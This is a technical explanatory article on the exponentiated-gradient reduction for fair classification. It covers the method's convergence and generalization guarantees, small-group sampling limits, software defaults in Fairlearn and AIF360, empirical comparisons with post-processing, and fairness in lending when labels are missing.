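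## What the method guarantees on a fixed sample, and what the proof assumes

Agarwal and colleagues proved three theorems about their algorithm. Theorem 1 bounds the number of rounds the algorithm needs to get close to a saddle point. Theorem 2 shows that any pair of strategies close to a saddle point gives the lender a classifier with nearly the lowest possible error and limited constraint violations, both on the sample and on new applicants. Theorem 3 gives settings for which the computation adds no more error than the sampling does.

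### The constraint player's regret limits the gap

After t rounds, the algorithm has an average classifier, an average set of multipliers and a gap νₜ, which is the most that either player could gain by deviating from these averages. Theorem 1 states that

νₜ ≤ B log(|K| + 1) / (ηt) + ηρ²B

Here B is the cap on the multipliers, η is the step size, |K| is the number of constraints and log is the natural logarithm. ρ is the largest absolute difference between a constraint's value and its tolerance, over all constraints and all classifiers in H.

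The proof tracks the learner's loss, which is L(hₜ, λₜ) in round t. V is the average of this loss over T rounds.

1. The constraint player runs Hedge, so its total income is at most R below what any fixed multipliers would have earned, where R = B log(|K| + 1)/η + ηρ²BT. The 1 inside the logarithm comes from the extra option that carries no penalty. Because L is linear in the learner's probabilities, playing fixed multipliers against h₁, …, h_T earns the same on average as playing them against the uniform mixture Q̂. No multipliers can therefore earn more than V + R/T against Q̂.
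2. The learner best-responds in every round, so no other classifier would have paid less than V on average. Because L is also linear in the multipliers, facing λ₁, …, λ_T costs the same on average as facing their mean λ̂. Every classifier therefore pays at least V against λ̂.
3. When Q̂ and λ̂ play each other, the payment must lie between V and V + R/T. The constraint player cannot push it above that range and the learner cannot push it below, so neither can gain more than R/T. Dividing R by T gives the bound in Theorem 1.

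A smaller step size η reduces the term ηρ²B but makes the other term fall more slowly. Agarwal and colleagues set η = ν/(2ρ²B), where ν is the accuracy the lender wants. This makes the fixed term ν/2, and the other term falls to ν/2 after 4ρ²B² log(|K| + 1)/ν² rounds. Doubling the cap or halving ν quadruples the number of rounds. Going from 4 constraints to 1,000 multiplies it by only 4.3.

### From a small gap to a fair and accurate classifier

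Suppose the algorithm has stopped with a gap of at most ν. Let x be the largest amount by which Q̂ violates any constraint on the sample, or zero if it violates none, and let Q be any randomized classifier that satisfies all the sample constraints. Considering two possible deviations is enough to bound both the error of Q̂ and x.

If the constraint player moved its whole budget B to the most violated constraint, the learner would pay err(Q̂) + Bx. This can exceed the current payment by at most ν. If the learner switched to Q instead, it would pay at most err(Q), because Q breaks no constraint and the multipliers cannot be negative. The current payment can exceed this by at most ν. Therefore

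err(Q̂) + Bx ≤ err(Q) + 2ν

Since Bx is never negative, the error of Q̂ is at most 2ν above that of the best classifier that satisfies the constraints. Two errors can differ by at most 1, so x is at most (1 + 2ν)/B.

The proof assumes that at least one classifier satisfies the constraints. For parity and equalized odds, this is always true if H contains a rule that accepts everyone. The same bounds hold if the lender replaces the error with another average cost scaled to lie between 0 and 1, such as one that weights a default three times as heavily as a lost customer.

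The bound on x allows for an extreme case in which breaking the constraint removes all of the error, so it can be very loose. In the earlier example with the classifiers h₁ and h₂, a cap of 2 and ν = 0.01 give a bound of 0.51, although even h₁ exceeds its tolerance by only 0.15. The multipliers at the saddle point sum to 1.5 in that example, so breaking the constraint by x lowers the error by at most 1.5x. The inequality becomes 2x ≤ 1.5x + 0.02, so x is at most 0.04. With a cap of 10, the same calculation gives 0.0024. The theorem uses the cruder bound because the lender doesn't know the sum of the multipliers before training.

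### Millions of rounds in theory, dozens in practice

Under parity or equalized odds, the constraint values lie between −1 and 1 and the tolerances between 0 and 1, so ρ is at most 2. The number of rounds is then at most 16B² log(|K| + 1)/ν².

| Constraint | B | ν | Rounds, at most | Error above the best, at most | Excess violation, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, 2 groups | 10 | 0.1 | 260,000 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
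| Parity, 2 groups | 10 | 0.01 | 26 million | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Equalized odds, 2 groups | 10 | 0.01 | 35 million | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Parity, 50 groups | 10 | 0.01 | 74 million | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Parity, 2 groups | 100 | 0.01 | 2.6 billion | 0.02 | 0.01 |

These figures apply only to the sample. Each round calls the training routine twice, so 26 million rounds require about 52 million calls, or more than a year and a half of computing if each call takes a second. Even then, the guarantee allows an excess violation of up to 0.10, which is not very fair. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of standard descriptions of fairness methods, warns in its entry on the grid-search version that two groups may differ by twice the chosen bound. The excess could therefore widen the difference between them by as much as 0.20.

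Actual runs are far shorter. In an example notebook for AIF360, an open-source fairness toolkit that wraps Fairlearn's code, the algorithm took 29 calls to the training routine to impose equalized odds on census income data. Fairlearn stops after 50 rounds by default, with a cap of 100.

The two sets of numbers are compatible because Theorem 1 gives a limit for the worst possible problem, while the algorithm measures the gap on the problem it is given. In the example with h₁ and h₂, ρ is only 0.25, and with B = 2 and ν = 0.01 the theorem allows about 16,000 rounds. The algorithm stopped by round 40, using a step size of 2 instead of the 0.04 that the theorem requires. Fairlearn's code also starts with a large step, 2/B, and shrinks it only when the gap stops improving. With a cap of 100 and ν = 0.01, that first step is at least 1,600 times the step size required for the theorem's guarantee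 when ρ is 2.

Such shortcuts do not weaken the guarantee on error and violation, because the proof applies to any pair Q̂ and λ̂ with a measured gap of ν, however the algorithm found them. If Fairlearn reaches its limit of 50 rounds, it returns the best mixture found so far, and the lender can substitute that mixture's gap for ν in the bounds. With a cap of 100, a gap of 0.03 would mean an error at most 0.06 above the best and an excess violation of at most 0.011. A lender who stops early loses the assurance, before training, that the gap will be small.

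Longer runs also require storing more models. Practitioners prefer grid search for large models because it needs less memory, according to *FIFA* (2022), which presents a method for making fairness carry over from imbalanced training data to new cases.

### From the sample to new applicants

A classifier that the lender chose because it did well on a sample will usually do somewhat worse on new applicants. Because the algorithm uses the data to choose a classifier, the proof needs uniform convergence, a bound that holds for every classifier in H at once, rather than a bound for one classifier fixed in advance.

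Agarwal and colleagues measure the richness of H by its Rademacher complexity, R(H), which is roughly how well the best classifier in H can match random coin tosses. A family that can match noise can also fit chance patterns in a particular sample. For most families in use, including linear rules with bounded weights and neural networks, R(H) shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of records.

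Each constraint combines averages over particular sets of people, such as all young applicants. If nⱼ people in the sample belong to set j, then with probability at least 1 − δ the average on the sample differs from the true average by at most

2R(H) + 2/√nⱼ + √(ln(2/δ) / (2nⱼ))

for every classifier in H, with R(H) taken at sample size nⱼ. Mixing does not make this worse, because the average for a mixture is a weighted average of those for its members.

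The tolerances include extra slack because of this sampling error. Let Q* be the most accurate randomized classifier that satisfies the true constraints. Q* may violate them on the sample by chance, and then the algorithm's error could not be usefully compared with that of Q*. The lender therefore raises the tolerance of each constraint k by εₖ, which is at least the sum of the sampling errors of the averages in that constraint, so that Q* satisfies the sample constraints with high probability.

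The slack enters the final bound twice. Q̂ may use up the extra tolerance on the sample, and its true violation may exceed its sample violation by another εₖ. Theorem 2 accordingly gives

err(Q̂) ≤ err(Q*) + 2ν + a term of order 1/√n

value of constraint k ≤ tolerance + (1 + 2ν)/B + 2εₖ

Theorem 3 sets ν proportional to 1/√n and B proportional to √n, so that both computational terms shrink at least as fast as the sampling error. The worst-case number of rounds grows as n², so ten times as many records may need a hundred times as many rounds.

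### Small groups

The sampling error of a constraint depends on nⱼ, the number of people it applies to, not on n. Suppose one group makes up 160 (2%) of the bank's 8,000 records, and 16 of its members repaid. The third column below gives the last two terms of the sampling bound with δ = 0.01. The fourth gives the usual 95% margin for a single classifier, fixed in advance, whose true rate is 30% or 70%.

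| People | Number | Sampling terms in the bound | Margin for one fixed classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sample | 8,000 | 0.04 | ±0.01 |
| The 2% group | 160 | 0.29 | ±0.07 |
| Repayers in that group | 16 | 0.91 | ±0.22 |

The error for the small group is about seven times that for the whole sample, since √50 is about 7. Parity compares the group's rate with the overall rate, so its slack is at least 0.29 + 0.04 = 0.33. Theorem 2 doubles this, and the resulting limit of about 0.66 excludes very little because two rates cannot differ by more than 1. For equalized odds, the bound on the group's true positive rate is useless.

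The theorem's constants are pessimistic, but the margin in the last column is too small because it ignores that the lender chose the classifier using the same data. Even so, a margin of seven percentage points is more than many tolerances allow. With 16 repayers, each person changes the true positive rate by about six points.

More data helps only if it includes more members of the group, so another 8,000 records from everyone else would leave the group's error unchanged. To reduce the group's sampling terms to 0.05, the lender would need records from about 5,300 group members, or about 263,000 records in total if the group's share stayed at 2%. A related method in *Unleashing Linear Optimizers for Group-Fair Learning and Optimization* (Alabi, Immorlica and Kalai, 2018) has the same weakness, because its bounds on running time and the number of examples grow as the smallest group's share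 falls.

*FIFA* addresses the problem within the game by changing the learner's objective to favour classifiers with a particular balance of margins between the classes, where a margin is an example's distance from the decision boundary. The constraint player proceeds as before, and the limit on the number of rounds has the same form as in Theorem 1. But even with a better training objective, a lender cannot learn much about the repayment behaviour of a group from which it has seen only 16 repayers.

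### The exact learner does not exist

All of these results assume that the cost-sensitive learner finds the true minimum, which is the least realistic assumption in the batch setting. The number of wrong decisions jumps only when the decision boundary crosses an applicant and is constant otherwise, so an optimiser has no slope to follow. Even finding the best linear rule is hard when no linear rule separates the repayers from the others. More generally, Alabi and colleagues state that, without assumptions about how the labels arise, many problems of finding a near-best classifier are intractable for some large instances.

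Training routines therefore minimise a surrogate, a smoother loss that penalises wrong decisions indirectly. Logistic regression and least squares both do this. Suppose four applicants have savings of 0, 1, 2 and 12 thousand dollars, and only the last two repaid. A cut-off at 1.5 classifies all four correctly. A least-squares line fitted to the labels (1 for repaid, 0 for not) crosses ½ at 3.75, because the applicant with 12 shifts the crossing point to the right. The lender therefore rejects the applicant with 2, who would have repaid.

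Agarwal and colleagues, who invented the method, also rely on surrogates. In their work on fair regression, they found that an exact reduction would turn n records into a data set whose size grows faster than n, because each record has to appear at many thresholds. They instead solved the step heuristically, by least squares on the original n records. Cotter and colleagues wrote that one of their own algorithms is not "actually implementable" because it relies on an oracle.

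A poor learner can also make the stopping test unreliable, because the test uses the same routine to measure how much the learner could lower its cost by deviating. Suppose that in the example with h₁ and h₂ the routine never finds h₂. The multipliers rise to the cap of 2, where h₁ costs 0.40. The routine finds no classifier with a lower cost, so the measured gap shrinks towards zero and the algorithm stops and returns h₁, which violates the tolerance by 0.15. The true gap is 0.10, because h₂ would have cost only 0.30. The lender can detect the violation without an oracle by computing the acceptance rates on the sample, but it has no comparable check on whether a more accurate fair classifier exists.

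The usual reply is that this difficulty has little to do with fairness, since a lender who wants only accuracy faces the same minimisation and already uses heuristics that often work. The reduction confines the hard part to one subroutine, and the constraints add a manageable number of calls to it. Theorists call an algorithm oracle-efficient if it runs in polynomial time given such a subroutine. *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation* (2019) gives this definition and another limit on oracle calls, which grows with 1/ν². Alabi and colleagues conclude that with few groups, optimising a group objective is not much harder than optimising average performance.

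This answers the worst-case objection well, but it is a weaker answer for heuristics. In the game, the training routine receives versions of the lender's records with very unequal weights and sometimes reversed labels, and a routine that does well on the original records may do badly on these.

Approximate oracles still give a guarantee if their shortfall has a known limit. Boubekraoui and colleagues proved that if every call returns a classifier whose Lagrangian is within τ of the minimum, the gap grows by at most τ. In the proof of Theorem 1, other classifiers could now have an average Lagrangian as low as V − τ, instead of V, and the rest of the argument is unchanged. The error bound becomes 2ν + 2τ and the bound on excess violation becomes (1 + 2ν + 2τ)/B. With B = 10, ν = 0.01 and τ = 0.02, the error bound rises from 0.02 to 0.06, while the violation bound rises only from 0.102 to 0.106.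 Cotter and colleagues obtained a similar result for constrained training in general, and it also depends on the size of the multipliers.

τ probably would not stay the same for every cap, because doubling all the costs doubles any given classifier's shortfall. Alabi and colleagues therefore define their oracle's tolerance in proportion to the size of the weights, as does *The Cost of a Reductions Approach to Private Fair Optimization* (Alabi, 2019). If the shortfall is τ times the cap B, the error bound becomes 2ν + 2τB and the bound on excess violation becomes (1 + 2ν)/B + 2τ. With τ = 0.002 and ν = 0.01, raising the cap from 10 to 100 lowers the violation bound from 0.106 to 0.014 but raises the error bound from 0.06 to 0.42. With an exact learner, a higher cap only increases the running time, but here it also weakens the accuracy guarantee.

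The required precision can be very high. For convex constraints on n group losses, Alabi and colleagues require a tolerance of ε²/(12ε + 6n) to reach an accuracy of ε. With four losses and ε = 0.1, that is about 0.0004. Nobody can certify that an ordinary training run on a neural network comes this close to the minimum.

Cotter and colleagues replaced the zero-sum game with a non-zero-sum one in which the learner minimises a smooth proxy for each constraint, while the constraint player still sets the penalties according to the original constraints. This allows gradient training and keeps the original constraints approximately satisfied. However, the equilibrium is of a weaker kind, and the accuracy guarantee compares the result only with models that satisfy the proxies.

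### Five assumptions about the setting

The proof has the same structure with an approximate learner, but the bounds are weaker. The proof also relies on five features of the batch setting, each of which fails in at least one of the repeated settings.

1. **Independent draws from one distribution.** The sampling bound treats the people in each set as independent draws, and it assumes that new applicants come from the same distribution.
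2. **Labels for everyone.** The lender needs Yᵢ for every record to compute the error and the costs. Under equalized odds, it also needs the label to know which constraints apply to a person.
3. **Conditioning events that past decisions do not affect.** A constraint may average over young applicants or over repayers, but the membership of these sets has to be the same whichever classifier the lender uses. Otherwise the constraints would not be linear in the learner's probabilities.
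4. **Constraints that are fixed and known.** The constraint player computes every violation from the same matrix M and the same tolerances in each round, and the regret bound compares its income with that of one fixed set of multipliers.
5. **Fairness only on average.** The theorems bound the violation of the mixture Q̂. The individual classifiers, which keep alternating between unfair and inaccurate ones in the example, may break the constraints by any amount, since no applicant receives a decision until the algorithm has stopped.

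## Experiments, software and later comparisons

The proofs assume an exact cost-sensitive learner, which no lender has, so the method's practical value depends on how well it works with ordinary training routines. Agarwal and colleagues tested it with logistic regression and with gradient-boosted decision trees, which add up the predictions of many small trees, each correcting the errors of those before it.

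### The 2018 experiments

They used four public data sets and split each at random into 75% for training and 25% for testing.

| Data set | Records | What the classifier predicts | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 48,842 | Income above $50,000 a year | Gender |
| COMPAS | 7,918 | Reoffending | Black and white defendants |
| Law school | 20,649 | Passing the bar exam | Black and white students |
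| Dutch census | 60,420 | Having a prestigious occupation | Gender |

A second version of the Adult data had four groups, which combined gender with race (white or non-white).

Agarwal and colleagues compared the reduction with three baselines. Two came from Kamiran and Calders and applied only to parity. Reweighting gives each training record a weight so that group and label are no longer correlated. Relabelling trains a classifier, changes the labels of the records closest to its decision boundary until the disparity disappears, and then trains again. The third baseline was the post-processing method of Hardt and colleagues, which uses separate thresholds for each group. Only post-processing needs to know the group at decision time, so Agarwal and colleagues included the group among the features to give every method the same information. They therefore did not test the reduction without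 the group at decision time, although working without it is one of the method's main advantages.

The experiments ran the reduction with tolerances from 0.001 to 0.1 and plotted test error against the largest distance between any group's rate and the overall rate. Error varied much less than disparity, and almost every method removed much of the disparity with little loss of accuracy. The exception was the Dutch census, where error rose most in relative terms.

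The reduction generally matched or beat the baselines, within statistical uncertainty. Relabelling often produced classifiers with both higher error and higher disparity than another method's. Reweighting gave efficient trade-offs but often left a substantial disparity. Post-processing made the disparity statistically indistinguishable from zero, but sometimes had higher error than the reduction at a similarly small disparity.

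Grid search sometimes did not reach the lowest disparities on the training data, but it came very close to the full algorithm on the test data. Agarwal and colleagues did not run grid search on the four-group version of Adult because the grid would have had too many dimensions.

### Fairlearn and AIF360

Agarwal and colleagues published their code under the name Fairlearn, and the library is still under development. piwheels' *fairlearn*, a package index page, dates version 0.14.0 to 7 June 2026. The user supplies a constraint and any training routine that accepts features, labels and weights. Fairlearn lists these defaults in its documentation for version 0.9:

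| Setting | Default | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| eps | 0.01 | Sets the cap on the multipliers to 1/eps, or 100 |
| max_iter | 50 | Limits the number of rounds |
| nu | None | Sets the gap at which the algorithm stops; by default the library chooses it from the statistical uncertainty in the error |
| eta0 | 2.0 | Sets the initial step size, before division by the cap |
| run_linprog_step | True | Looks for the best mixture of the classifiers found so far after each round |

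The first setting, eps, is easy to misread because the documentation still describes it as the allowed violation of the constraint, although a note adds that since version 0.5.0 it has only set the cap. The tolerance is now part of the constraint the user supplies. A lender who raises eps from 0.01 to 0.1 to permit a larger disparity therefore leaves the tolerance unchanged and lowers the cap from 100 to 10, which weakens the guarantee that the classifier will stay within that tolerance.

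AIF360 wraps Fairlearn's code, so it has the same defaults. It also adds a setting, on by default, that removes the protected attribute from the training data. A default AIF360 run therefore differs from the 2018 experiments, in which the classifiers could use that attribute. In AIF360's example on census income data, the classifier's average odds error (the average of the gaps between groups in true and false positive rates) was about 0.024 for sex and 0.025 for race.

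*BiMi Sheets* reports no clear statement in either library's documentation of which kinds of protected attribute the method can handle, such as whether it supports more than two groups. The Alan Turing Institute's *Exponentiated Gradient Reduction*, a guide for practitioners, warns that the method can converge slowly, is sensitive to the step size and tolerance, and needs heavy computation because it retrains the model repeatedly.

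### The case for post-processing

The strongest challenge to the 2018 results came from Cruz and Hardt (2023). In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, they defend post-processing, which Hardt helped invent, against the many methods presented as improvements on it, including the reduction. They identified two errors in earlier comparisons.

One error was to compare methods at different levels of slack. Researchers usually applied post-processing to achieve exact equality while allowing competing methods a small disparity, which could lower their error. The 2018 experiments have this problem. Agarwal and colleagues compared post-processing with the reduction where both disparities were statistically indistinguishable from zero, but on a small test set this criterion allows sizeable disparities. On the COMPAS test set of about 1,980 people, even with two groups of equal size and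 acceptance rates near 50%, a gap of four percentage points would be within the 95% sampling error. To compare methods at the same slack, Cruz and Hardt wrote a linear program that post-processes a model to any chosen level.

The other error was to compare methods that started from different models. A fair classifier may look good only because its underlying scores are more accurate. Cruz and Hardt addressed this with "unprocessing", which chooses new thresholds for each group in a finished classifier to maximise accuracy, with no fairness constraint. Suppose model A is 82% accurate with a disparity of 0.30, and model B is 80% accurate with a disparity of 0.05. Neither is better on both accuracy and disparity. If unprocessing raises B's accuracy to only 81%, A has the more accurate scores, and post-processing A to a disparity of 0.05 should make it at least as accurate as B.

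Cruz and Hardt trained 11,000 models on six data sets. Five came from a US census survey and had between 0.6 and 2.3 million records each, and the sixth was a survey of medical spending. In each of 11 scenarios, they trained 20 combinations of base model and fairness method, with 50 random settings of each. The main experiments imposed equalized odds across four racial groups. For each data set, they unprocessed all 1,000 models, picked the most accurate one on validation data, and post-processed it to a range of disparities in steps of 0.01.

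On the test data, this one model matched or beat all the others at every level of disparity, within 95% confidence intervals. Among the competitors that used boosted trees, the two best were the reduction and FairGBM, a boosting method with built-in constraints. But the reduction took about ten times as long to train as the unconstrained trees.

The most accurate model was sometimes one trained with a fairness method. In predicting who would change address, it was a boosted-tree model trained by grid search over the multipliers. Cruz and Hardt concluded that in such cases the fairness method had helped by finding better scores, and suggested that its extra computing time might be the reason. Their result therefore concerns applying thresholds to the best available scores, which may come from a fairness method.

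Under the earlier theorem, post-processing loses nothing if the original scores are the best possible. Cruz and Hardt suspect that boosted trees come close to such scores on tabular data, which would make their result consistent with the theorem. They did not test images or text.

This evidence favours post-processing for a lender who has tabular data, wants equalized odds and may use the applicant's group when deciding. Post-processing also needs much less computation. The evidence does not help a lender who cannot use the group, because that lender cannot set a separate threshold for each group. The standard software has also lagged behind this research. According to its release notes, Fairlearn *v0.13.0*, from October 2025, added slack to its threshold method for every constraint except equalized odds, the one Cruz and Hardt studied.

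### More than two outcomes

Boubekraoui and colleagues extended the reduction to decisions with more than two outcomes, such as low, medium and high risk. In each round, the algorithm gives every training record one score per class, which combines the reward for a correct prediction with the current penalties. It relabels the record with the highest-scoring class if that score is positive, and weights the record by its largest absolute score.

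This is the original method when there are two classes, but it loses information when there are more. Suppose a record's numbers for three classes are 2.0, 1.9 and −1.0. Choosing the second class instead of the first would lose only 0.1, while choosing the third would lose 3.0. The training routine receives the first class as the label with a weight of 2.0, so it treats both mistakes as equally bad. The convergence guarantee covers this simplification only if the resulting classifier is still close to the learner's best response.

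Boubekraoui and colleagues tested the method by ten-fold cross-validation on seven data sets with three or more classes, using logistic regression as the base model. They ran three versions, which imposed parity, equalized odds or both. In 90.5% of the comparisons, at least one version beat plain logistic regression on both fairness and F1 score, a measure of predictive accuracy. This figure somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because only one of the three versions had to win each comparison. Predictions became less accurate mainly on the Crime and Obesity data, which had the most classes.

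The experiments also included three two-class data sets, where parity alone and equalized odds alone are the same as the 2018 method. On the Adult data, imposing parity made the gaps in error rates worse than with no constraint at all. The combined version reduced every measure of disparity on all three data sets, but it was not clearly better than equalized odds alone. It was among the undominated solutions in seven of nine comparisons, while equalized odds alone was among them in eight.

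Blackbox, the post-processing method in this study, adjusts a trained classifier to satisfy equalized odds. It had a worse overall trade-off than logistic regression with no correction. This result conflicts with Cruz and Hardt less than it seems to, because Boubekraoui and colleagues did not compare Blackbox with the other methods at matched levels of slack. Six of their seven multi-class data sets also had fewer than 7,000 records, whereas Cruz and Hardt used much larger samples and post-processed the most accurate of 1,000 models.

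The best method also depended on the base model. DEMV, a pre-processing method, produced the best set of trade-offs with random forests, while the reduction did so with XGBoost, a type of boosted tree. A ranking of fairness methods from one base model may therefore not hold for another.

### Predicting who stays in opioid treatment

*Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical application. It uses records of 366,825 outpatient treatment episodes in the United States for adults receiving medication for opioid use disorder. One task was to predict who would drop out early, as 54% did. A clinic could use such predictions to decide who receives reminders, counselling or help with transport. A false positive is a patient who the model wrongly predicts will drop out.

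The uncorrected models had far higher false positive rates for Black patients than for white patients. Wang and colleagues compared three corrections over ten runs. Each figure is the gap between the two groups' false positive rates, in percentage points.

| Base model | No correction | Reweighting | Reduction | Threshold adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 29.7 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
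| Random forest | 25.3 | 4.5 | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| Boosted trees | 26.8 | 3.2 | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| Neural network | 28.3 | 4.3 | Not run | 19.9 |

Reweighting, which needs only one training run, did about as well as the reduction here. The reduction did better on a second task, predicting who would stay for more than 180 days. It cut the racial gap to 0.4 points for random forests and 0.8 for boosted trees, compared with 5.7 and 5.0 for reweighting.

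Threshold adjustment usually left the smallest gap in the first task, in line with Cruz and Hardt's findings, but it did badly with the neural network. Wang and colleagues suggest that the network's scores were mostly near 0 or 1, so that moving a threshold changed few decisions. The reduction's results also varied more between runs than those of threshold adjustment. The standard deviation of the ratio of the two groups' false positive rates was about six times as large under the reduction with random forests and about three times as large with boosted trees.

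Wang and colleagues considered neural networks unsuited to weighting individual records, so they did not run the reduction on the neural network. The method does not seem to have this limit, since Cruz and Hardt combined it with neural networks. Resampling the records would also have avoided the need for weights.

All three corrections often narrowed a gap by raising one group's false positive rate, and sometimes both groups' rates rose, so a smaller gap did not always mean that anyone was better off. The models were only moderately accurate. The best had an AUROC of 0.69 for early dropout, meaning it ranked a random patient who dropped out above a random one who did not 69% of the time. Removing race, age and ethnicity from the inputs barely changed this accuracy and did not eliminate the gaps, presumably because other features contained much of the same information.

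### The same applicant, two different decisions

A randomized classifier can accept an applicant on one draw and reject an identical application on the next. This is hard to defend to the person affected, even if the groups have equal acceptance rates. If the classifier accepts an applicant with probability p, two independent draws will give different decisions with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half.

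In the earlier example with two classifiers, the lender used h₁ a quarter of the time and h₂, which accepts everyone, the rest of the time. Anyone whom h₁ rejects therefore has a 75% chance of a loan, and two independent draws would give that person different decisions 37.5% of the time. Since h₁ rejects 30% of the first group and 70% of the second, two draws would disagree for about 11% of the first group and 26% of the second. Members of the second group are more than twice as likely to have their outcome depend on chance. The constraint allows this because it limits only acceptance rates, and the mixture keeps both within the tolerance.

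Fairlearn's *Mitigation* defends randomization on the ground that many definitions of fairness require it. Fairlearn gives users access to the probabilities, so a lender can find every applicant whose decision depends on a random draw. It also accepts a fixed random seed, which makes the output reproducible. This helps an auditor check past decisions, but the applicant's result still depended on a random number.

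Another option is to draw one classifier and use it for everybody. Identical applicants would then always get the same answer, but the constraint would hold only on average over all possible draws, and the lender makes only one. In the example, the lender would have a one in four chance of drawing h₁ and permanently accepting 70% of one group and 30% of the other.

Derandomization avoids this by assigning each applicant to a classifier with a fixed rule. The lender could, for example, convert each application into a number between 0 and 1 with a scrambling formula and use h₁ when the number is below 0.25. Identical applications would get identical decisions, and the overall proportions would be approximately right. However, a trivial change to an application could alter the decision, so a person rejected by h₁ could change one irrelevant detail and reapply with a 75% chance of success. Rules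 that treat similar people similarly reduce this problem, but they use less of the scrambling that keeps the proportions right.

The lender can also insist on one deterministic classifier and accept lower accuracy. In the example, this raised the error from 0.325 to 0.40. The loss on real data may be much smaller, since grid search, which returns deterministic classifiers, nearly matched the full algorithm in the 2018 tests. But the loss is probably larger than it appeared in those tests, because Agarwal and colleagues plotted both methods' results as convex envelopes, which join neighbouring classifiers with straight lines. A lender can reach a point between two classifiers only by mixing them.

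Post-processing has the same difficulty when the constraint is exact. If the scores are more informative for some groups than for others, strict equalized odds requires partly random decisions for the better-predicted groups, so that their error rates match those of the others. Suppose that, at a false positive rate of 20%, the best thresholds give true positive rates of 70% in one group and 73% in another. Exact equality rules out using both thresholds, but a tolerance of 0.05 lets the lender use both without randomness. Cruz and Hardt computed an example in which a tolerance of 0.05 was also enough to make the optimal rule deterministic.

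## Lending when only accepted applicants reveal their labels

In those experiments, every record had a label. A lender's records have no labels for the applicants it turned down, because they never had the chance to repay. Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues (2019) studied this problem in *Equal Opportunity in Online Classification with Partial Feedback*, using the 2018 reduction as one component of their solution.

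In this model, applicants arrive one at a time, drawn independently from one unknown distribution. In each round, the lender chooses a randomized classifier, sees the applicant's features and group, and decides whether to accept. It sees the label only if it accepts. Theorists call this feedback "apple tasting", since you have to bite into an apple to find out whether it is good. Apple tasting is still an active research topic. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026), for example, studies a learner that may choose whom to classify next.

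The constraint is that in every round, the false positive rates of two groups may differ by at most a tolerance γ. These rates are defined over the whole population of applicants, not only those in the lender's records. The same results hold for false negative rates.

Two assumptions of the 2018 proof therefore fail. The lender does not have a label for everyone, and fairness on average over the rounds is no longer enough. The 2018 algorithm could repeatedly select a very unfair classifier during its computation, but each of the lender's rounds decides a real application, so the lender cannot use such a classifier in any round.

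### Equal rates in the records, unequal rates in the population

The obvious approach, running the 2018 method on the applicants whom the lender has accepted so far, can go wrong, as the following example shows. Each group has 1,000 people who would repay, half with long credit histories and half with short ones. In the past, the lender accepted all of them except 375 young people with short histories.

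| | Experienced | Young |
|---|---|---|
| Repayers in the population (long / short history) | 500 / 500 | 500 / 500 |
| Repayers in the lender's records | 500 / 500 | 500 / 125 |
| Repayers whom a new rule accepts | 500 / 300 | 500 / 0 |
| True positive rate in the records | 80% | 80% |
| True positive rate in the population | 80% | 50% |

The new rule satisfies equal opportunity exactly on the records, but it rejects half of the young people who would repay. It looks fair on the records because they leave out most of those it rejects. The same arithmetic applies to non-payers and false positive rates.

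Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, proved that this error tends to repeat past unfairness. If a lender used to go further down the list of creditworthy applicants in one group than in another, a rule that equalises true positive rates on its records will favour the first group again. In their simulated loan market, every rule whose equalised rate on the records was between 58% and 95% did so.

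They also used records of police stops in New York to train a model that decides whom to search for weapons. They adjusted it so that, among the people in the records, it targeted 11% of the innocent in every racial group. They estimated that, in the city's population, it would target 11% of innocent white people, 14% of innocent Black people and 20% of innocent white Hispanic people.

The same problem affects accuracy. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) simulates a lender that trains its model on past borrowers. The default rate among the applicants whom the model ranked safest was about 1.4% when measured on those borrowers, but about 21% when measured on a representative sample.

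Reweighting can sometimes correct the records. In the example, the lender could count each young repayer with a short history four times, which would give the true rate of 50%. Kallus and Zhou show that this works if past decisions depended only on recorded features. But if the lender had accepted no young applicants with short histories, there would be no records to reweight. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) studies what can still be inferred about the trade-off between fairness and accuracy when some labels are missing. To observe the missing labels, a lender has to lend to people it would otherwise reject.

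### Exploration has to be fair too

Exploration means making decisions partly for what they will reveal. Without a group constraint, a lender unsure about young applicants with short histories could accept more of them for a while. But this would raise the false positive rate among the young, and the constraint also applies during those rounds. The lender also cannot check beforehand which selective rules are fair, because it does not yet have the labels.

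Accepting everyone and rejecting everyone are both fair for any population, since the first gives both groups a false positive rate of 100% and the second gives both a rate of 0%. Any mixture of the two is also fair. Bechavod and colleagues start by accepting everyone because only accepted applicants reveal their labels.

Demographic parity is easier to handle when labels are missing, because it does not depend on them. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) leaves parity out for that reason and studies the harder case where decisions also change later applicants. A lender whose only fairness constraint was parity would still need labels to make its rule accurate, but not to satisfy the constraint.

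When false positive rates must be equalised, some uncertainty about fairness remains however long the lender explores. An algorithm that must stay within the tolerance γ in every round therefore cannot, in general, match the best randomized classifier that satisfies γ. Bechavod and colleagues measure regret against that classifier but allow the lender a slightly larger tolerance, γ + β, where β is the fairness gap.

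### Building a fair oracle

Their algorithm has four steps.

1. Accept the first T₀ applicants and record whether they repay.
2. Use these labels to build a "fair oracle". This is a routine that takes any set of costs and returns a nearly cheapest randomized classifier whose false positive rates on the exploration data differ by no more than the tolerance.
3. Reduce each answer from the oracle to a mixture of two classifiers.
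4. In the remaining rounds, run a learning algorithm that chooses among such pairs.

The second step uses the 2018 method, but with separate data for the costs and the constraint. The costs come from the later rounds, and the constraint's false positive rates always come from the T₀ exploration records.

Bechavod and colleagues also improve on the 2018 guarantee. The general bound on the excess violation, (1 + 2ν)/B, is small only if the cap B on the multipliers is large. They show that a cap of 2 is enough if the family H includes, for each group, a rule that accepts exactly that group.

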